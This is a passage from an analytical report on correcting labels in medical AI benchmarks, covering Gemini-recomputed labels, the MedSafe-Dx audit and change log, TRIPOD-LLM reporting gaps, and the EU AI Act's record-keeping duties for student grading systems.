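The old labels almost certainly understated the models' ability, but the size of the gap is less certain. Nearly all the new labels came from Gemini, not physicians. The models being graded had the same kinds of tools as Gemini and may share some of its mistakes, which the new labels would count as correct. Part of the gap comes from allowing a model to decline. The original labels always required an answer, so a model that rightly declined to answer the 66 impossible questions got no credit. Those questions could account for up to 7 points of the gap.

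Training on wrong labels can also make a model less accurate. The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on the same 4,593 questions. They rewarded one copy for matching the original labels and the other for matching the recomputed ones. On the 50 physician-labelled questions, the first copy averaged 38.4% late in training and the second 51.9%. Physicians, rather than Gemini, determined the correct answers for this test, but these are the questions on which the choice of label matters most. On a separate medical examination and two later versions of the benchmark, the second copy's advantage was only about one point.

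### Keeping track of versions

Ye and colleagues kept the original, recomputed and final labels separate. In the final set, the physicians' answers replace Gemini's on the 50 questions they reviewed. Where those answers showed that Gemini had consistently misapplied a scoring rule, the researchers also revised the labels on other questions that used the rule. This is sensible, but some labels therefore changed because of a physician's answer about a different patient. A good record would mark these labels so that nobody mistakes them for ones a physician had checked.

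The benchmark's creators also made their own corrections, posting versions 1.1 and 1.2 in November 2025 and starting a separate "Verified" release in December. According to Ye and colleagues, version 1.2 replaced about 70% of the original test questions and annotations, the release notes were brief, and the "Verified" release included no explanation of how it was verified.

When Ye and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 62.6% on version 1.0 and 80.5% on version 1.2. Without a record linking old questions to new ones, nobody can tell how much of that 18-point rise came from better labels and how much from different questions. A score reported without a version number is even harder to interpret. In January 2026, Anthropic reported 54.4% for the same model without naming the version. Ye and colleagues infer that it was 1.0 because their own result on that version was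 closer to Anthropic's, though still 8 points higher.

### MedSafe-Dx and its change log

Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) documents its corrections in much more detail, though the account comes from the benchmark's maker. The benchmark gives a model a summary of a synthetic patient's symptoms. The model should escalate dangerous cases, for example by recommending an urgent referral, and leave the others to routine care.

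An earlier version based its labels on a fixed severity for each disease. Clinicians reviewing models' answers noticed that many answers marked as failures looked reasonable, so the company audited 150 cases against a new reference standard. The new standard produced a decision for 142 of them, and the old labels differed from it in 37. The fixed severities caused 25 of these differences. In one case, a patient on a blood thinner had anaemia and black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding, but the label was "benign" because uncomplicated anaemia usually is.

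The old labels had penalized some safe answers and missed some unsafe ones. Seven models together had received the heaviest penalty 156 times, and 67 of those penalties were for answers that were safe by the new reference. The models had also given 325 unsafe answers, 140 of which the benchmark had passed or left unscored.

Cortico Health Technologies replaced the labels with written rules. For each rule, the report lists its trigger, its medical source, the number of patients it affects and, if reviewers tested it, how often they agreed with it. The rules set aside cases where the right answer can't be determined from the summary. This applies to 26,526 of the 109,938 adults in the underlying dataset, or about 24%.

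Excluding doubtful cases makes the remaining labels more reliable but also makes the test easier. In the audit, 27.0% of models' answers on excluded cases were unsafe according to the reference, compared with 14.8% on retained ones. The company also had reviewers read a sample of excluded cases, and in the second of two validation rounds they would have escalated 38 of 46. The final scores alone don't show that the test leaves out so many patients who probably needed urgent attention.

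The company set the pass criteria in advance and drew 250 new cases for each validation round. The first round failed three criteria, mainly because of one group of cases, which the company then excluded. Agreement between the rules and the reviewers rose from 92.3% in the first round to 96.6% in the second. The report includes the failed round, so readers can see that almost all of this gain came from excluding hard cases. Without them, first-round agreement would have been 96.0%. The company also withdrew one rule after reviewers agreed with it on only seven of nine cases.

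A dated change log links each decision to the file that records it. According to the report, the company had to re-run 25 failed answers from one model, and the new log overwrote the old one, so the company can't tell how many had failed because they were unreadable.

The biggest weakness is that some of the models being ranked helped with the corrections. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were the reviewers in both rounds, and Fable also settled their disagreements. Claude Opus 5.5 helped the company draft the rules. In the resulting ranking of 20 models, Opus came first, Fable second and Astra fourth. The reviewers couldn't see the true diagnosis or the rules, but a model could still make the same mistaken judgement as reviewer and as candidate. The company flags all three models' results for this reason. When it published the report on 1 October 2026, its clinical advisers had not finished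 checking the new ratings.

### Reporting standards

Many published studies leave out simpler information than a list of changed verdicts. The systematic review *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* assessed studies against TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 guideline for reporting research on language models. It found that data descriptions were frequently incomplete, prompt details were often missing, and few researchers shared their code. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* describes reporting in radiology as inconsistent and notes that a model can give different outputs for the same input. Without the prompt and settings, another team can't fairly test whether a verifier would make the same corrections.

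A study can report the usual points well and still leave out its corrections. *The performance of large language models in dentomaxillofacial radiology* used criteria adapted from TRIPOD-LLM to assess the dataset, the evaluation of the model and the reference standard. A study could describe its experts, their instructions and their level of agreement without publishing which verdicts they changed, so readers could assess the process but not the individual corrections.

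Researchers who study model judges have also begun to use the guideline. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, which tested six open-weight judges on German clinical texts, followed TRIPOD-LLM. Adding a file of original and revised verdicts to such a study would take little work if the file contained no patient data.

### Student grading under the EU AI Act

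Schools in the European Union will be legally required to keep some records. The EU AI Act treats systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, and Article 26 requires organisations that use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to override its output, and the design must help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

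These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. The new date for uses in education is 2 December 2027, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all three articles.

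Article 12 covers tracing how a system operates and spotting risks, but it doesn't specifically require a log of each changed mark, the reason for the change and what the reviewer could see. A medical school that wants to audit its corrections will have to ask for those fields when it buys or builds the system.
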